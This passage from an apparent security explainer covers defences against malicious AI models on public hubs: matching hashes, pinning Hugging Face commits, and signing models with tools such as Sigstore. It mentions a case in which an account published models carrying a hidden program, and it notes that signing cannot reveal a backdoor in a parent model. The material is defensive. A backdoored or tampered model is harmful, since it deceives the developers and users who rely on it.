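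A hash can also identify a file that someone has renamed or moved. KIberblick recognised the copy on Ollama without downloading the model, because the hash listed there matched one in the Malspark analysis. Companies can search their own servers for the five malicious models in the same way.

Pinning a model means specifying an exact revision, so that the loading software doesn't fetch the newest one. Hugging Face gives each change to a repository its own identifier, called a commit hash. The developer examines one version and copies its commit hash into the line of code that loads the model. A branch name, such as "main", doesn't work because it normally points to the newest version.

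A developer who had pinned a Mir2k model on 25 November would not have received the command added the next day, but the hidden program would still have been on their disk. Pinning protects a developer from later changes, but doesn't help if the pinned version is already malicious. It also keeps out fixes, so someone has to review new versions and update the pin. KIberblick recommends that teams record both the commit and the hash, then distribute the reviewed file from their own storage.

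### Signing a model

If an attacker takes over a publisher's account, they can replace both the file and the hash listed beside it. A cryptographic signature prevents this as long as the attacker doesn't also have the publisher's private key. Signing a model usually works as follows:

1. The publisher creates a pair of keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other.
2. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the model and puts the hashes in a list.
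3. The software uses the private key to compute a signature for the list, and the publisher uploads both with the model.
4. The developer's software uses the public key to check that the signature matches the list.
5. It then computes the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the list.

An attacker who alters a file also has to alter the list, but can't validly sign the new list without the private key. The developer still has to know that the public key belongs to the right publisher. A system called Sigstore helps by linking a temporary key to the publisher's login and recording each signature in a public log, where publishers can look for signatures they didn't make.

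Tools for signing models are available, but hubs have mostly left publishers to decide whether to use them. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool in April 2025, and Nvidia began signing the models in its own catalogue that year. Hugging Face marks signed changes as verified but doesn't require publishers to sign. The five-hub comparison by Digregorio and colleagues lists no signature checks among the hubs' protections, and PyTorch Hub had no automatic integrity checks.

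The original developer's signature no longer matches a model once it has been quantized, which changes every weight file, or fine-tuned. The accounts that repackage other developers' models could sign their own copies, which would prove who made the copies but not that they were made from the genuine weights. To check that, a developer would have to repeat the conversion from the signed original and compare the results.

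A signature shows that the holder of a key published a file and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't show that the weights are safe. Mir2k could have signed both of its models, and every check would have succeeded. The supplier of a parent model with a backdoor could do the same, although a signature tied to a real identity would make it easier to hold the supplier responsible if somebody later found the backdoor.
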